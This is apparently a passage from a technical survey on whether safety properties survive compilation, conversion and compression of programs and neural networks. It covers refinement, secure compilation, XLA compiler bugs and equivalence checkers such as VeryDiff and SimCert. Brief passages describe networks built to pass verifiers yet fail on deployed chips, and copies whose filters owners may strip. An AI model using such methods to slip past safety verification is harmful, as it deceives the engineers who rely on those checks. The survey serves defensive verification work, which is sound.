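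The same thing can happen in ordinary software. Suppose an email server's specification lets it list an employee's messages in any order, so that it can conveniently use the order in which they are stored on disk. A server that chooses the order based on the contents of the boss's inbox also meets this specification. Every list it returns is correct, and the leak appears only when someone compares two runs with the same employee inbox but different contents in the boss's inbox.

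Fixing the order solves only part of the problem. The server may take longer to answer when the boss has more mail. Even if the response time is constant, the server may write to memory in a pattern that depends on the mail, and another customer's program on the same cloud computer may be able to detect that. Leaks through something other than the output are called side channels.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, describe a version of a message-passing system that tells the sender when the recipient's queue is full. The recipient can then signal to the sender by filling or emptying the queue, even where the security policy forbids it. An ordinary refinement proof can accept both this version and a secure one, because it may compare only the contents of the queues. Sun, Zhao and colleagues also analysed the multicore version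 of ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems that keep programs separate, and found two covert channels already known from the single-core version. Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, warn that compiler optimisations may also silently bring back timing leaks that programmers had removed.

Refinement does preserve some hyperproperties, which Clarkson and Schneider identify as those closed under subsets. If a set of runs satisfies such a condition, so does every subset. "Two runs with the same public inputs never have different public outputs" is closed under subsets, since removing runs cannot create an offending pair. "The possible outputs do not depend on the secret" is not, as the secret bit example showed. A correct compiler therefore preserves the standard form of secrecy, provided that an observer of the target sees only what an observer of the source would see.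 If the target also reveals its running time, Abate and colleagues show that the guarantee holds only against observers who cannot measure time. Two runs with identical public outputs may take 42 and 43 units of time, and that difference can reveal the secret.

One remedy is to let the compiler base its free choices only on public information. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, use the example of a program that reads a username u, which may leak, and a passphrase s, which may not. They record everything an eavesdropper might learn from the run, such as which memory addresses the program uses and which branches it takes, and call this record k. They require a single function f such that k = f(u) in every run, whatever s is. The compiler can choose any suitable f, but it must choose it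 once, before s is chosen. Otherwise f could be the function that always returns s, and the passphrase would leak.

They proved that a compiler from a C-like language to machine code maintains this kind of guarantee. *Non-interference Preserving Optimising Compilation* (Rosemann, Hack and Garg, 2025) proves that a general code transformation, reusable for several standard optimisations, preserves secrecy. Compilation can therefore preserve secrecy, but proving that it does requires a theorem stronger than refinement.

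### Which AI requirements are of which kind

Many requirements on AI systems concern one run at a time. Examples include the 10-volt rule and a rule that an AI agent must never use a tool without permission. Another is Clarkson and Schneider's rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. They wrote it for ordinary software, but it suits agents well. Refinement preserves all of these requirements.

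Other requirements apply to pairs of runs. An assistant's answer to one customer should not depend on another customer's files. A lending policy should make the same decision if only the applicant's ethnicity changes, and a small change in a camera image should not make a robot turn the other way. For a policy that gives one answer per input, if one of these conditions holds for a set of runs, it also holds for every subset of them, so refinement preserves it.

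ε-equivalence preserves them only approximately. If the source's outputs on two inputs differ by at most L, the target's differ by at most L + 2ε, because each of the two outputs may move by ε. That may be acceptable for robustness to small changes in an image, but it can be useless for secrecy. Suppose the source always commands 6 volts regardless of a secret bit, and the copy commands 6.00 volts when the bit is 0 and 6.04 when it is 1. The copy is within 0.05 volts of the source, and anyone with a good voltmeter can read the secret.

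Rates are even harder to handle, because refinement considers only whether a behaviour can happen, and a requirement such as "the model refuses at least 99% of harmful requests" depends on how often it happens. If a language model samples its answers and refuses some request 99 times in 100, complying is still one of its possible behaviours, so a copy that always complies is a refinement of it. Refinement can also violate a limit on average response time over all runs, which is Clarkson and Schneider's example, because removing the fast runs raises the average. Most safety measurements on language models are rates, so anyone checking a copy has to compare frequencies.

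### When the surrounding software is hostile

Everything so far assumes that the translated program runs as intended, but a policy usually runs inside larger software, which an attacker may control. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a cryptographic library whose source code provably cannot leak a server's private key. Engineers compile the library and link it into a large application written in C or C++. An attacker who takes over the application through a memory bug can then read the key. The proof covered only surrounding code that obeys the rules of the source language, and the attacker's code doesn't obey them.

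To rule this out, one needs a stronger kind of preservation. Write P for the source program, P↓ for its compiled version and C[P] for P running inside surrounding code C. The condition is that if hostile code C_T can produce a run t together with P↓, then some source-language code C_S can produce the same run together with P:

C_T[P↓] produces t ⟹ there is a C_S such that C_S[P] produces t

Every attack on the compiled program must already have been possible against the source. The compiled program then keeps any single-run property that the source keeps in all surroundings.

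This condition does not protect secrets. It allows a different C_S for each run, so if hostile code prints the private key, some source program could have printed the same digits by a lucky guess. Detecting the leak requires comparing two runs with different keys, because no single program can guess both. Abate and colleagues confirm this with a toy compiler that makes private variables readable. The compiler satisfies the condition for every single-run property but does not preserve secrecy.

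To preserve single-run properties, a system has to stop hostile code from altering the program's internal data. To preserve secrecy, it must also stop hostile code from reading that data. Safety properties are among the easier ones to preserve, because a violation always shows up in a finite part of a run, so one needs to explain only that part. For the motor controller, it would be enough to stop other programs on the chip from changing the weights or bypassing the controller, even if those programs could read the weights.

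For AI policies, it helps to separate hostile inputs from hostile surroundings. A relation that holds for every input in X also holds for any input an attacker picks from X, which is a large advantage over a score on sampled inputs. But no relation between inputs and outputs covers an attacker who can open the policy's file. Suppose a company runs a language model on its own servers behind a filter, then releases an exact copy that runs on phones. The owner of a phone may be able to remove the filter or retrain the weights. The copy may therefore be less safe than the original service, whose safety depended partly on the server.

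### Matching the method to the change

The method for checking a translation depends largely on what the translation left intact. Conversion keeps the network's weights and structure, so engineers can check whether the two versions agree exactly on each operation. This is translation validation in Leroy's sense, and it requires no trust in the conversion software. If the new chip rounds differently, the results may differ slightly, and engineers can then use the margin rule to determine whether the difference matters.

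Compression changes the weights but usually keeps the layers, so each layer of the copy has a counterpart in the source. Engineers can use this to bound the difference between the two networks' outputs directly. Suppose they analyse the two motor controllers separately and find that each commands between 0 and 10 volts. From those ranges alone, they can conclude only that the commands differ by at most 10 volts. If they instead track how far apart the two networks' values can get at each layer on the same input, they may obtain a bound of 0.05 volts. Teuber and colleagues developed a method of this kind for networks of equal depth, and it helps most when the weights are similar. The engineers then compare the bound with the source's margin. If the policy chooses among options, they can usually show agreement only where the source is confident.

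After distillation into a different architecture, the layers no longer correspond, and a direct proof about the target is usually the better option. Daggitt and colleagues divide such a proof into three parts. For their car, they are:

1. Any controller that obeys the rule about v + 2s − s′ keeps the car on the road.
2. If a network meets a certain numerical condition, then the controller built around it obeys that rule.
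3. This particular network meets the condition.

If the engineers later swap in a distilled network with the same inputs and outputs, they have to repeat only part 3, which an automatic verifier can attempt.

Part 2 is easy to get wrong, although it looks trivial. The software rescales positions from between −4 and 4 metres to between 0 and 1 before passing them to the network, so the readable rule becomes the condition that 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y must lie strictly between 2.75 and 5.25. Few people could tell from this condition whether it keeps a car on the road. The researchers built their tool, Vehicle, to derive such conditions automatically from a readable rule and to use the same rule during training.

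Like any certificate, a direct proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. Network size also limits what can be proved. Daggitt and colleagues report that specialised automatic verifiers can handle networks with up to millions of neurons, while proof assistants on their own have handled only a few hundred.

Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer, so engineers have to sample. They run the source and the copy on the same prompts and compare how often each one violates the required safety properties. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a violation, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000, but only for prompts drawn in the same way, and an attacker will draw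 them differently.

Where possible, it is better to enforce a requirement in ordinary software around the language model than in the model itself. For example, a short program can block network access once an agent has read a private file, whichever model the agent uses. Engineers can verify this program by the usual methods, and they then do not need to show that a distilled or compressed model learned the rule.

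## Converting the same network to another format or chip

Conversion is the kind of translation most like compiling, because the weights and the intended function stay the same. But a conversion involves several programs, any of which can introduce an error. It is also harder than it seems to determine which function the original network computes.

### From a trained network to a running one

Engineers usually begin by exporting the network from the training software to an exchange format such as ONNX. The exported file describes a graph in which each node is an operation and each connection carries a tensor (an array of numbers) to the next operation. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this export as largely manual and unverified. ONNX also has no formal semantics. Its documentation has a single sentence on convolution, the main operation in many image networks, stating that the operator takes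 an input and a filter and computes the output. It refers readers to other software, such as PyTorch, for details. Anyone who wanted to prove an exporter correct would first have to define ONNX's operations formally.

A compiler then rewrites the graph to make it run faster. Google's XLA, for example, replaces certain patterns in the graph with faster equivalents. If a network adds a border of zeros to an image and then applies a convolution, XLA can merge the two steps, because its convolution operation can also add the border.

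The next step is code generation, which turns the graph into instructions for a particular chip. On Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), the compiler merges chains of operations into single blocks of code, called fusions. It also cuts the tensors into tiles that fit in the chip's small, fast memory. In *XLA from the Trenches*, Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) sampled about 200,000 graphs from Google's production systems. More than 40% had over 10,000 nodes, even counting each fusion as one node.

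The calculation may also vary when the chip runs the code. Cordeiro and colleagues note that some software chooses among several convolution algorithms while the network is running, and that parallel processors do not always produce the same result when they repeat a calculation.

### Which arithmetic counts as the original

Most chips store fractional numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so around 100 million the available numbers are 8 apart. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

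(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first calculation, the chip cannot store 100,000,001, so it rounds to 100,000,000 and the 1 disappears. With exact arithmetic, both calculations would give 1. A neural network adds up long lists of products in every layer, so a conversion that changes the order of addition will usually change the outputs, though mostly in the last few digits.

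Engineers therefore have to decide what the copy should match. They could choose the function that the network defines over the real numbers, which is easy to reason about and which most graph rewrites preserve exactly. But ordinary chips round their results, so every copy will deviate from that function, and the engineers would have to bound the deviation. Or they could require the copy to match the source's floating-point result bit for bit, which is easy to test on any given input. But this would rule out most useful optimisations, because regrouping a sum can change its last bit.

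One compromise is to accept every result that some permitted order of operations could produce. Szász and colleagues similarly define a deployed network's value on an input as the set of all outputs that can occur in a given environment, meaning the hardware and software that run it. A conversion is then correct if the copy's outputs always belong to the source's set, which is refinement in the compiler sense. But the set can be too large to be useful, as with the sum above, where it contains both 0 and 1.

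A more precise copy is not always acceptable, as Cano and colleagues found. A program rounded each number x to 16 bits, converted it back to 32 bits and subtracted the result from x to get the rounding error. The compiler kept x in a 32-bit register and skipped the rounding, so the chip computed x − x = 0 for all 131,072 numbers in the tensor. Zero is the correct answer in real arithmetic, where nothing is rounded, so an engineer who used real arithmetic as the reference would have approved the faulty code.

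### Proving that graph rewrites are correct

Proofs have gone furthest in graph rewriting. *TorchProbe* (2023) describes an earlier system, built in Coq, whose rewrites of tensor programs all have proofs. The paper also warns that such proofs require expertise and a lot of manual work, and need updating as the compilers change. In *TensorRight*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) automated such proofs for the rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier, which makes replacements like the one with the border of zeros.

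These rules should hold for tensors of any size and with any number of axes (a list has one axis, a table two). Testing a few cases is risky, as one of the paper's examples shows. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 4, one procedure keeps the first half (1, 2) and another keeps every second number (1, 3). Both then replace every entry after the first with zero and return 1, 0, so a rule that swaps one procedure for the other is correct for lists. But the rule is wrong for every tensor with two or more axes. In a table, the last step replaces only the entries outside both the first row and the first column, so if the first row is 1, 2, 3, 4, one procedure leaves 1, 2 there and the other leaves 1, 3.

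An automatic solver can treat the size of an axis as an unknown whole number, but it cannot check infinitely many numbers of axes. Arora and colleagues proved that, for each rule, checking every number of axes up to some bound is enough to show that the rule holds for any number. Their program, TensorRight, calculates the bound and gives the cases up to it to a solver, which either proves each one or looks for a counterexample. For 110 rules, the solver needed to check only one case.

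XLA's simplifier has 175 rules. TensorRight could express 121 of them and proved 115, all but seven in under a second. The proofs can also help a compiler produce faster code, because developers often restrict a rule when they are unsure of it. XLA's developers excluded images with zeros inserted between the pixels from the rule about borders, and said in a comment that they had chosen not to think about that case. TensorRight proved a version of the rule that covers it.

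The proofs have three limits. They treat fractional numbers as real numbers, so they would allow a rule that replaces (a + b) − a with b, even though this changes the result from 0 to 1 in the 32-bit example. They cover none of the 29 rules that change a tensor's memory layout. And they apply to the researchers' restatement of each rule, so XLA's own code may still implement a correct rule wrongly.

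A quarter of the XLA defects that Cano and colleagues classified were in the graph simplifiers and rewrites. One rule replaces the running total of a constant c with c × 1, c × 2, c × 3 and so on. The rule is sound, but one program rounded its constant, 1.75, down to 1 before computing the total. The compiler left out the rounding, so the result was 1.75, 3.5 and so on instead of 1, 2 and so on.

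### Checking one conversion at a time

The alternative is translation validation. TorchProbe mentions an early example for MLIR, a widely used toolkit for building compilers, which relies on an automatic solver. *Axon* (2026) describes a compiler that uses a solver to check each of its own transformations. For example, it may have to scale each row i of a matrix by a number rᵢ and multiply the result by another matrix. It can do the scaling before or after the multiplication, because

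Σₖ (rᵢ aᵢₖ) bₖⱼ = rᵢ Σₖ aᵢₖ bₖⱼ

The solver accepts the swap because the distributive law is one of its axioms. That law holds only approximately in floating point, so the check again supports equality only over the real numbers.

Some checks are weaker than proofs. The optimiser in *How well does graph superoptimization transfer?* (2026) normally compares graphs using a list of known equivalences. If the list lacks the relevant law, the optimiser may reject a correct rewrite, which sacrifices some speed but does no harm. It can also compare short "fingerprints" of the graphs, but matching fingerprints do not prove the graphs equivalent.

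Other tools compare whole models. Developers split large models across many chips, and an error in the split can change what the model computes. TrainVerify, a system from 2025, checks that a plan for distributed training is mathematically equivalent to a plain description of the model. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026) write in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* that TrainVerify handles large models by working in stages and shrinking the tensors.

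Zhan and colleagues compare versions that different programmers wrote. Many language models exist both in Transformers, a library of reference implementations, and in vLLM, which is built to run them fast. Their tool, Emerge, runs both versions on the same inputs and works through the two graphs as follows:

1. Match the inputs and weights, allowing for differences such as a table stored with its rows and columns swapped.
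2. Wherever both graphs apply the same operation to matched values, mark the results as equal.
3. Where the operations differ but the resulting numbers agree, propose a general rule that would explain the agreement.
4. Try to prove the rule with a solver. If the solver cannot handle the operations, test the rule on random inputs instead.
5. Repeat until the final outputs match, or report the earliest difference that remains unexplained.

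Emerge found the two versions equivalent for five models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, taking between 11 seconds and about six minutes. It used 86 rules, counting repeats, proving 64 and only testing the other 22. The tested rules mostly involve attention, the operation by which a language model relates parts of a text to each other, because vLLM performs it in specialised code that the solver cannot analyse. The result therefore depends on random testing for some of the most intricate code in the model, and it covers only the paths that the chosen inputs trigger.

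Even so, the tool detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new ones, all of which developers confirmed. In one of them, vLLM left out an adjustment that a Qwen model makes to its attention for long texts. The two versions differed only when the input exceeded the model's basic context length, so tests with short prompts could not have revealed the error.

*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes Trivet, a tool for checking low-level code transformations in LLVM, a general-purpose compiler toolkit. A language model writes proofs about the transformations, and Trivet accepts a proof only after the proof assistant Lean has checked it. So far the tool handles integer instructions and mostly code without loops, whereas neural networks consist largely of loops over floating-point numbers.

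### Faults in deployed systems

Testing alone misses many errors. XLA has nearly 200,000 test cases, and one full pass runs them well over a million times on various chips and simulators. Cano and colleagues still found more bugs by comparing compiled programs with reference versions and by having groups of AI agents search the compiler's code. Their work has led to fixes for over 142 bugs, with 103 more fixes under review. Most of these bugs were silent, meaning the program ran normally but returned wrong numbers. About 43% were in the lowest layers of the compiler, which TensorRight's proofs do not cover.

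One compiler update merged a convolution with a sum. To save a few bytes, the compiler left out a record of which parts of the sum the chip had already started, so the chip overwrote partial sums instead of adding to them. A customer's evaluation scores fell by a factor of 100. Another bug made a search system lose about 30% of its top-ranked results.

Engineers often split a fusion into parts to inspect the numbers inside it, but this changes how the compiler arranges memory and may remove the error they are looking for. In the rounding example, splitting the fusion forced the chip to store the numbers in 16 bits after all, and the result became correct. A safety test should therefore run on exactly the code that users will get, rather than on a debugging version.

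Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 shows how a compiler fault can affect a deployed language model. Before choosing the next token (piece of text), the software picks out the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to do this. A latent bug in XLA's TPU compiler miscompiled that method, which affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks (InfoQ, 2025). In the same period, a routing error and a misconfiguration of TPU servers degraded other Claude models. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip and the symptoms differed between them, so user reports "didn't point to any single cause". Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models while it was still investigating, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

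The compiler bug did not change the weights, so an evaluation of the same weights on another kind of chip would have measured a different system from the one these users had. The published accounts concern the quality of answers, but a fault in choosing tokens could just as easily remove the first word of a refusal.

Developers often check a conversion by comparing benchmark scores. *AdNanny* (2026) describes a team that moved the language model DeepSeek-R1 to different training software. The team aligned the individual operations, then compared benchmark scores with the reference implementation. The two versions scored 86.62% and 87.26% on a programming test, and 88.67% and 88.43% on a test of general knowledge. The team took this as confirmation that they were functionally equal. Scores this close make a gross error unlikely, but they cannot rule out a fault that appears only on inputs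 the benchmark lacks, like the one in Qwen.

### When a proof holds only for real numbers

Rounding can also invalidate a proof about the network itself. Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. Whenever the verifier has to round, it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value stays between them.

Suppose a safety rule requires some quantity in the network to be at least 0.5, and the network computes that quantity with the sum from earlier. If the verifier subtracts before it adds, it gets 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0 and then 0 + 1 = 1. Neither step requires rounding, so both bounds are 1 and the verifier reports that the network is safe. That result is correct for real-number arithmetic, but if the chip adds first, it gets 0 and breaks the rule.

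The verifier would have detected the problem if it had added the numbers in the same order as the chip. The chip's number format has no value between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, so the verifier would have used those two numbers as bounds for 100,000,000 + 1, and the bounds after the subtraction would have been 0 and 8. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is reliable for such sums if it uses the chip's number format and order of addition. They also prove that if the chip may add in any order, some orders the verifier could choose will give wrong bounds. Finding an order that is always safe is probably computationally very hard.

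An attacker can exploit such differences by preparing a network that behaves well in the verifier's arithmetic and badly on the deployed chip. Szász and colleagues built test networks of this kind from a classifier of handwritten digits. One classified 98.11% of the digits correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another, with the same weights. The researchers ran eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration failed at least two of the four kinds of test.

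They suggest making the deployment deterministic and having the verifier follow every detail of it, though they do not offer a verifier that solves the problem. Integer arithmetic would also help, because integer sums do not depend on the order of addition unless a number grows too large to store.

### Leaving room for rounding errors

A different approach applies the margin rule to rounding errors in a controller that acts repeatedly. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) develops this into a complete procedure, from a safety proof to code for a chip.

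In the paper's simplest example, a robot at distance p from a wall chooses a speed v towards it once every T seconds. The robot will not hit the wall before its next decision if p − Tv ≥ 0. If the robot can only move forwards, this rule is safe in real arithmetic but useless in practice. A robot that touches the wall must choose exactly v = 0, and the smallest error makes it collide. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because further small errors can still push it forwards.

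If the robot can also reverse, it can correct for errors. If δ is the largest possible error in its speed, the robot is safe as long as it always chooses v so that p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0. Before examining any network, Teuber and colleagues check that the safety model is robust, which means that in every situation some action stays safe whatever the errors are. If no such action exists, looking for a better network is pointless.

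They then check the controller itself. For the robot, they use a formula in place of a network:

v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10)

They set T to 1 and allow errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured position and the speed. If the robot is touching the wall (p = 0) but its sensor reports 0.25, the formula gives a speed of about −0.256, so the robot backs away. Even with the worst speed error, +0.25, the speed is about −0.006, so the robot does not collide. They proved that the controller is safe for all positions from 0 to 100, however long the robot runs.

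The last step is to generate code whose rounding error stays within the allowance. A 32-bit version had a maximum error of about 0.000005, far less than the permitted 0.25. The code generator could therefore reduce the numbers to 17 bits or fewer, which cut the running time from 68 clock cycles to 30.

The procedure also works for small neural networks, including one with more than 12,000 parameters that controls a car's distance from the vehicle in front. The existing safety model for this car was not robust because it assumed the car could brake at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues corrected the model and proved the network safe despite errors in its commands. Allowing for errors increased the verification time from about 2 minutes to 9, and generating the code took another hour and a half.

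When a network chooses between a few actions, the margin rule cannot guarantee the same choice if two actions score almost equally. Teuber and colleagues instead prove that whichever action the network chooses is safe. They did this for a second cruise controller and for two networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. The collision-avoidance networks needed 42-bit numbers to stay within the permitted error when every number had the same length.

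The guarantee is close to a verified compiler's because it covers the rounded calculation as well as the ideal one. Users still have to trust the code generator and the software that turns its output into a circuit. The method also requires a mathematical model of the robot, car or aircraft. The networks are about a million times smaller than the largest one that Emerge checked.

### Aviation standards

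Aviation regulators will want evidence about this step. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published guidance for machine-learning applications in the second issue of its concept paper on AI. The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and approving aircraft systems that use machine learning.

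EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the standard until mid-September 2025. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE at a meeting of the US aviation regulator, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The working group also plans a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error. EUROCAE's target date for that analysis is June 2027.

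## Bounding the difference between a network and its smaller copy

When a compressed copy keeps the layers of its source, a verifier can try to prove ε-equivalence by analysing the two networks together. The problem is coNP-complete, so every known method is very slow on some pairs of networks.

### An example with one neuron

Suppose a network has a single neuron, which computes ReLU(0.83x + 0.10) for inputs x between 0 and 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. To save memory, an engineer rounds the weight to the nearest quarter and the constant to the nearest eighth, so the copy computes ReLU(0.75x + 0.125).

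Analysed separately, the source's output lies between 0.10 and 0.93, and the copy's between 0.125 and 0.875. From these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 0.93 − 0.125 = 0.805. But for that to happen, the source would have to receive x = 1 while the copy received x = 0. When both receive the same x, both ReLUs get positive numbers and leave them unchanged, so the difference is

(0.83x + 0.10) − (0.75x + 0.125) = 0.08x − 0.025

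This rises from −0.025 at x = 0 to 0.055 at x = 1, so the outputs never differ by more than 0.055.

Suppose a safety rule limits the output to 1.0. The source's maximum of 0.93 leaves a margin of 0.07. The copy's output differs from the source's by at most 0.055, so it can't exceed 0.985 and the copy obeys the rule. The bound of 0.805 would allow outputs up to 1.735, so it doesn't show that the copy obeys the rule.

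In this case the engineer could skip the comparison, because the copy's own range already ends at 0.875. A bound on the difference is more useful when a lot is known about the source, or when the original proof took a lot of work, as a proof about a whole car would. A single bound then shows that every result with enough margin also holds for the copy.

### Tracking the difference through the layers

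Teuber and colleagues built a tool called VeryDiff that does this for larger networks. It describes sets of values with zonotopes, in which each value is a centre plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. For example, an input between 0 and 1 is 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is an unknown. Before the ReLU, the source's neuron has the value 0.515 + 0.415e and the copy's has 0.5 + 0.375e. Both contain the same e, so subtracting the copy's value from the source's gives 0.015 + 0.04e, which again lies between −0.025 and 0.055.

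Simple subtraction stops working well when a ReLU's input is positive for some network inputs and negative for others. A zonotope cannot represent the bend in the ReLU exactly, so the tool encloses it in a straight band and adds a new unknown for the position within the band. Each network gets its own unknown, so the two do not cancel in the subtraction.

This happens in the example if x can range from −1 to 1. The largest true difference is still 0.055, but subtracting the two zonotopes after the ReLU gives a bound of about 0.42. VeryDiff avoids most of this loss by carrying a third zonotope for the difference itself:

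1. Start both networks with the same set of inputs and a difference of zero.
2. At each layer of weights, update the sets for the two networks. Update the difference with the formula: new difference = W₁ × (old difference) + (W₁ − W₂) × (copy's values) + (b₁ − b₂). Here W₁ and b₁ are the source's weights and constants, W₂ and b₂ are the copy's, and the copy's values are those entering the layer.
3. At each ReLU, adjust all three sets.
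4. At the output, read off the largest possible difference. If it is too large, cut the input region in half and analyse each half separately.

The formula in step 2 shows why similar weights help. If W₁ and W₂ are nearly equal, the layer adds little new difference, even when the values passing through it are large.

In step 3, the neuron in each network can be always positive, always negative or undecided, which gives nine combinations. If both are always positive, the difference stays the same, and if both are always negative, it becomes zero. If only one is always negative, the difference is the other neuron's output or its negative. In the other three combinations, VeryDiff has to approximate and adds a new unknown to the difference. When both neurons are undecided, the approximation relies on a ReLU being able to shrink the gap between two numbers but never widen it.

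In the example with x from −1 to 1, the difference before the ReLU lies between −0.105 and 0.055, so it also does afterwards. The bound is therefore 0.105 instead of 0.42. That is still more than the margin of 0.07, so the region has to be cut. Two cuts are enough:

| Inputs | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.065 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.055 |

When a network has many inputs, VeryDiff estimates how strongly each one affects the outputs and splits the range of the most influential one. Because it splits only input ranges, it may never settle some questions. Both networks must have the same number of layers, but the layers can differ in width because VeryDiff can pad the narrower one with zeros.

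### What VeryDiff could prove

One set of tests used 45 networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, each with 300 neurons in its hidden layers (those between input and output). Other researchers had pruned 5% to 30% of the neurons. Each tool had two minutes per question to prove or refute that the outputs of a network and its pruned copy differed by less than 0.05 in a given region. Of 306 questions, VeryDiff proved 150 and refuted 153, while α,β-CROWN, one of the fastest general-purpose verifiers available, proved 121 and refuted 150. On questions both tools solved, VeryDiff's median speed was 15.4 times that of α,β-CROWN. The gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because Teuber and colleagues ran every tool on a single processor thread and α,β-CROWN can use graphics cards.

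Another set used a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs, one per pixel, and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. With 5% of the neurons removed, VeryDiff found proofs for 352 of 701 questions and α,β-CROWN found proofs for 175, but α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples (110 against 62).

Teuber and colleagues also ran VeryDiff without the third zonotope to measure how much it contributes. The number of proofs fell from 352 to 23 on the digit classifier, but only from 150 to 149 on the collision-avoidance networks. Those networks have just five inputs, so splitting the input region is probably enough for most of the proofs. Splitting achieves little on the digit classifier because it halves the range of only one input at a time, and there are 784 inputs.

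The largest networks in the tests had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 2.9 million weights. In one experiment, Teuber and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights from digit classifiers and retrained them. They then used VeryDiff to check 3,200 claims about the copies, with a generous ε of 1.0. It proved 484, refuted 310 and left the other 2,406 unsettled.

Retraining makes the difference harder to bound because it changes the weights. On small networks that classify grains of rice, tracking the difference between the two networks often made proofs more than 100 times as fast when their weights were close, but the speedup shrank as the weights grew further apart. The speedup was also smaller with four hidden layers than with two, probably in part because approximation errors build up from layer to layer.

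Teuber and colleagues note that VeryDiff, like the other available equivalence tools, lacks a principled argument that its results hold in floating-point arithmetic, so they left quantised networks out of their tests. Engineers who use a bound from one of these tools for a quantised copy must bound the chip's rounding errors separately and subtract that bound from the margin.

### Why it does not help with choices

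For policies that choose the highest-scoring option, tracking the difference does not make top-1 equivalence easier to prove. The obstacle is again inputs where two options almost tie, because even a tiny difference between the networks can change the choice. The proof then has to rely on each network's own set, and the third zonotope, which tracks the difference, only adds computing time. In one set of tests, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 1,401 cases with the third zonotope and 1,433 without it.

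Bounding the difference becomes useful again if the copy has to agree with the source only where the source is confident, because the source's top option then leads the others by a guaranteed margin.

Teuber and colleagues tested this weaker requirement on networks that classify particles for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, with at most 80 neurons per layer. VeryDiff completed 77 proofs and α,β-CROWN completed 18. Where both succeeded, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast. VeryDiff took 300 seconds to prove that one copy agreed with its source wherever the source was at least 90% confident. Without the third zonotope, VeryDiff had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes.

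But 1,427 of the 1,600 questions had counterexamples, partly because some of the pruned copies were poor. One network's accuracy, for instance, fell from 75% to 46% after it lost 30% of its neurons. Some of the successful proofs are also very limited, because they apply only where the source is at least 99.99999% confident.

### Allowing a small share of exceptions

A proof of ε-equivalence fails if a single input breaks the bound. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes this requirement. It certifies that the two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the input region, measured by volume. With γ = 99.99%, the copy may deviate by any amount on the remaining 0.01%.

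Their tool, SimCert, also tracks the difference layer by layer. If pruning has removed a neuron, SimCert inserts a dummy that always outputs zero, so that the layers line up. This gives two simple formulas, one never above the true difference and one never below it. SimCert then treats the inputs as independent random numbers and bounds the probability that either formula goes beyond ε.

For this last step, an earlier system called PROVEN used Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only how widely a quantity can range. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also considers its variance σ², a measure of how far it typically strays from its average:

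P(Z − average ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3))

Here Z is the random quantity and M is the furthest it can get from its average. If Z usually stays near its average, σ² is small and so is the bound. Li and colleagues expect this for compressed copies because the two networks are so similar.

They illustrate the improvement with an input x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the limit ε on its size is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that at least 13.9% of inputs are within the limit, and Bernstein's guarantees 23.6%. Both figures are far too low. At least 78% of inputs must be within the limit, because the upper bound never exceeds 0.43 and the lower bound falls below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.56, which is 22% of the range. Such a direct calculation is harder with thousands of input variables.

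Li and colleagues tested SimCert on image classifiers with five layers of 2,048 neurons (about 23 million weights). They pruned 1% to 15% of each network and measured how far 30 randomly chosen pixels could vary before the guarantee failed. With γ = 99.99%, the permitted range was 9% to 20% larger than with a guarantee for every input. They allowed larger values of ε for the more heavily pruned copies, so the results for different amounts of pruning are not directly comparable.

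That is a modest gain for giving up certainty. Even if real inputs are spread evenly over the region, an exception rate of 0.01% means one exception about every 17 minutes at ten decisions a second. Real inputs usually aren't spread evenly, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. An attacker would also search for the exceptions. This kind of certificate is better suited to estimating how often a copy will misbehave than to showing that it never will.

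These are among the largest networks for which anyone has certified the difference between a source and its copy, but Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model is more than 1,300 times larger. SimCert also handles only simple feed-forward networks, and Li and colleagues leave transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to future work.

### Reusing the source's proof

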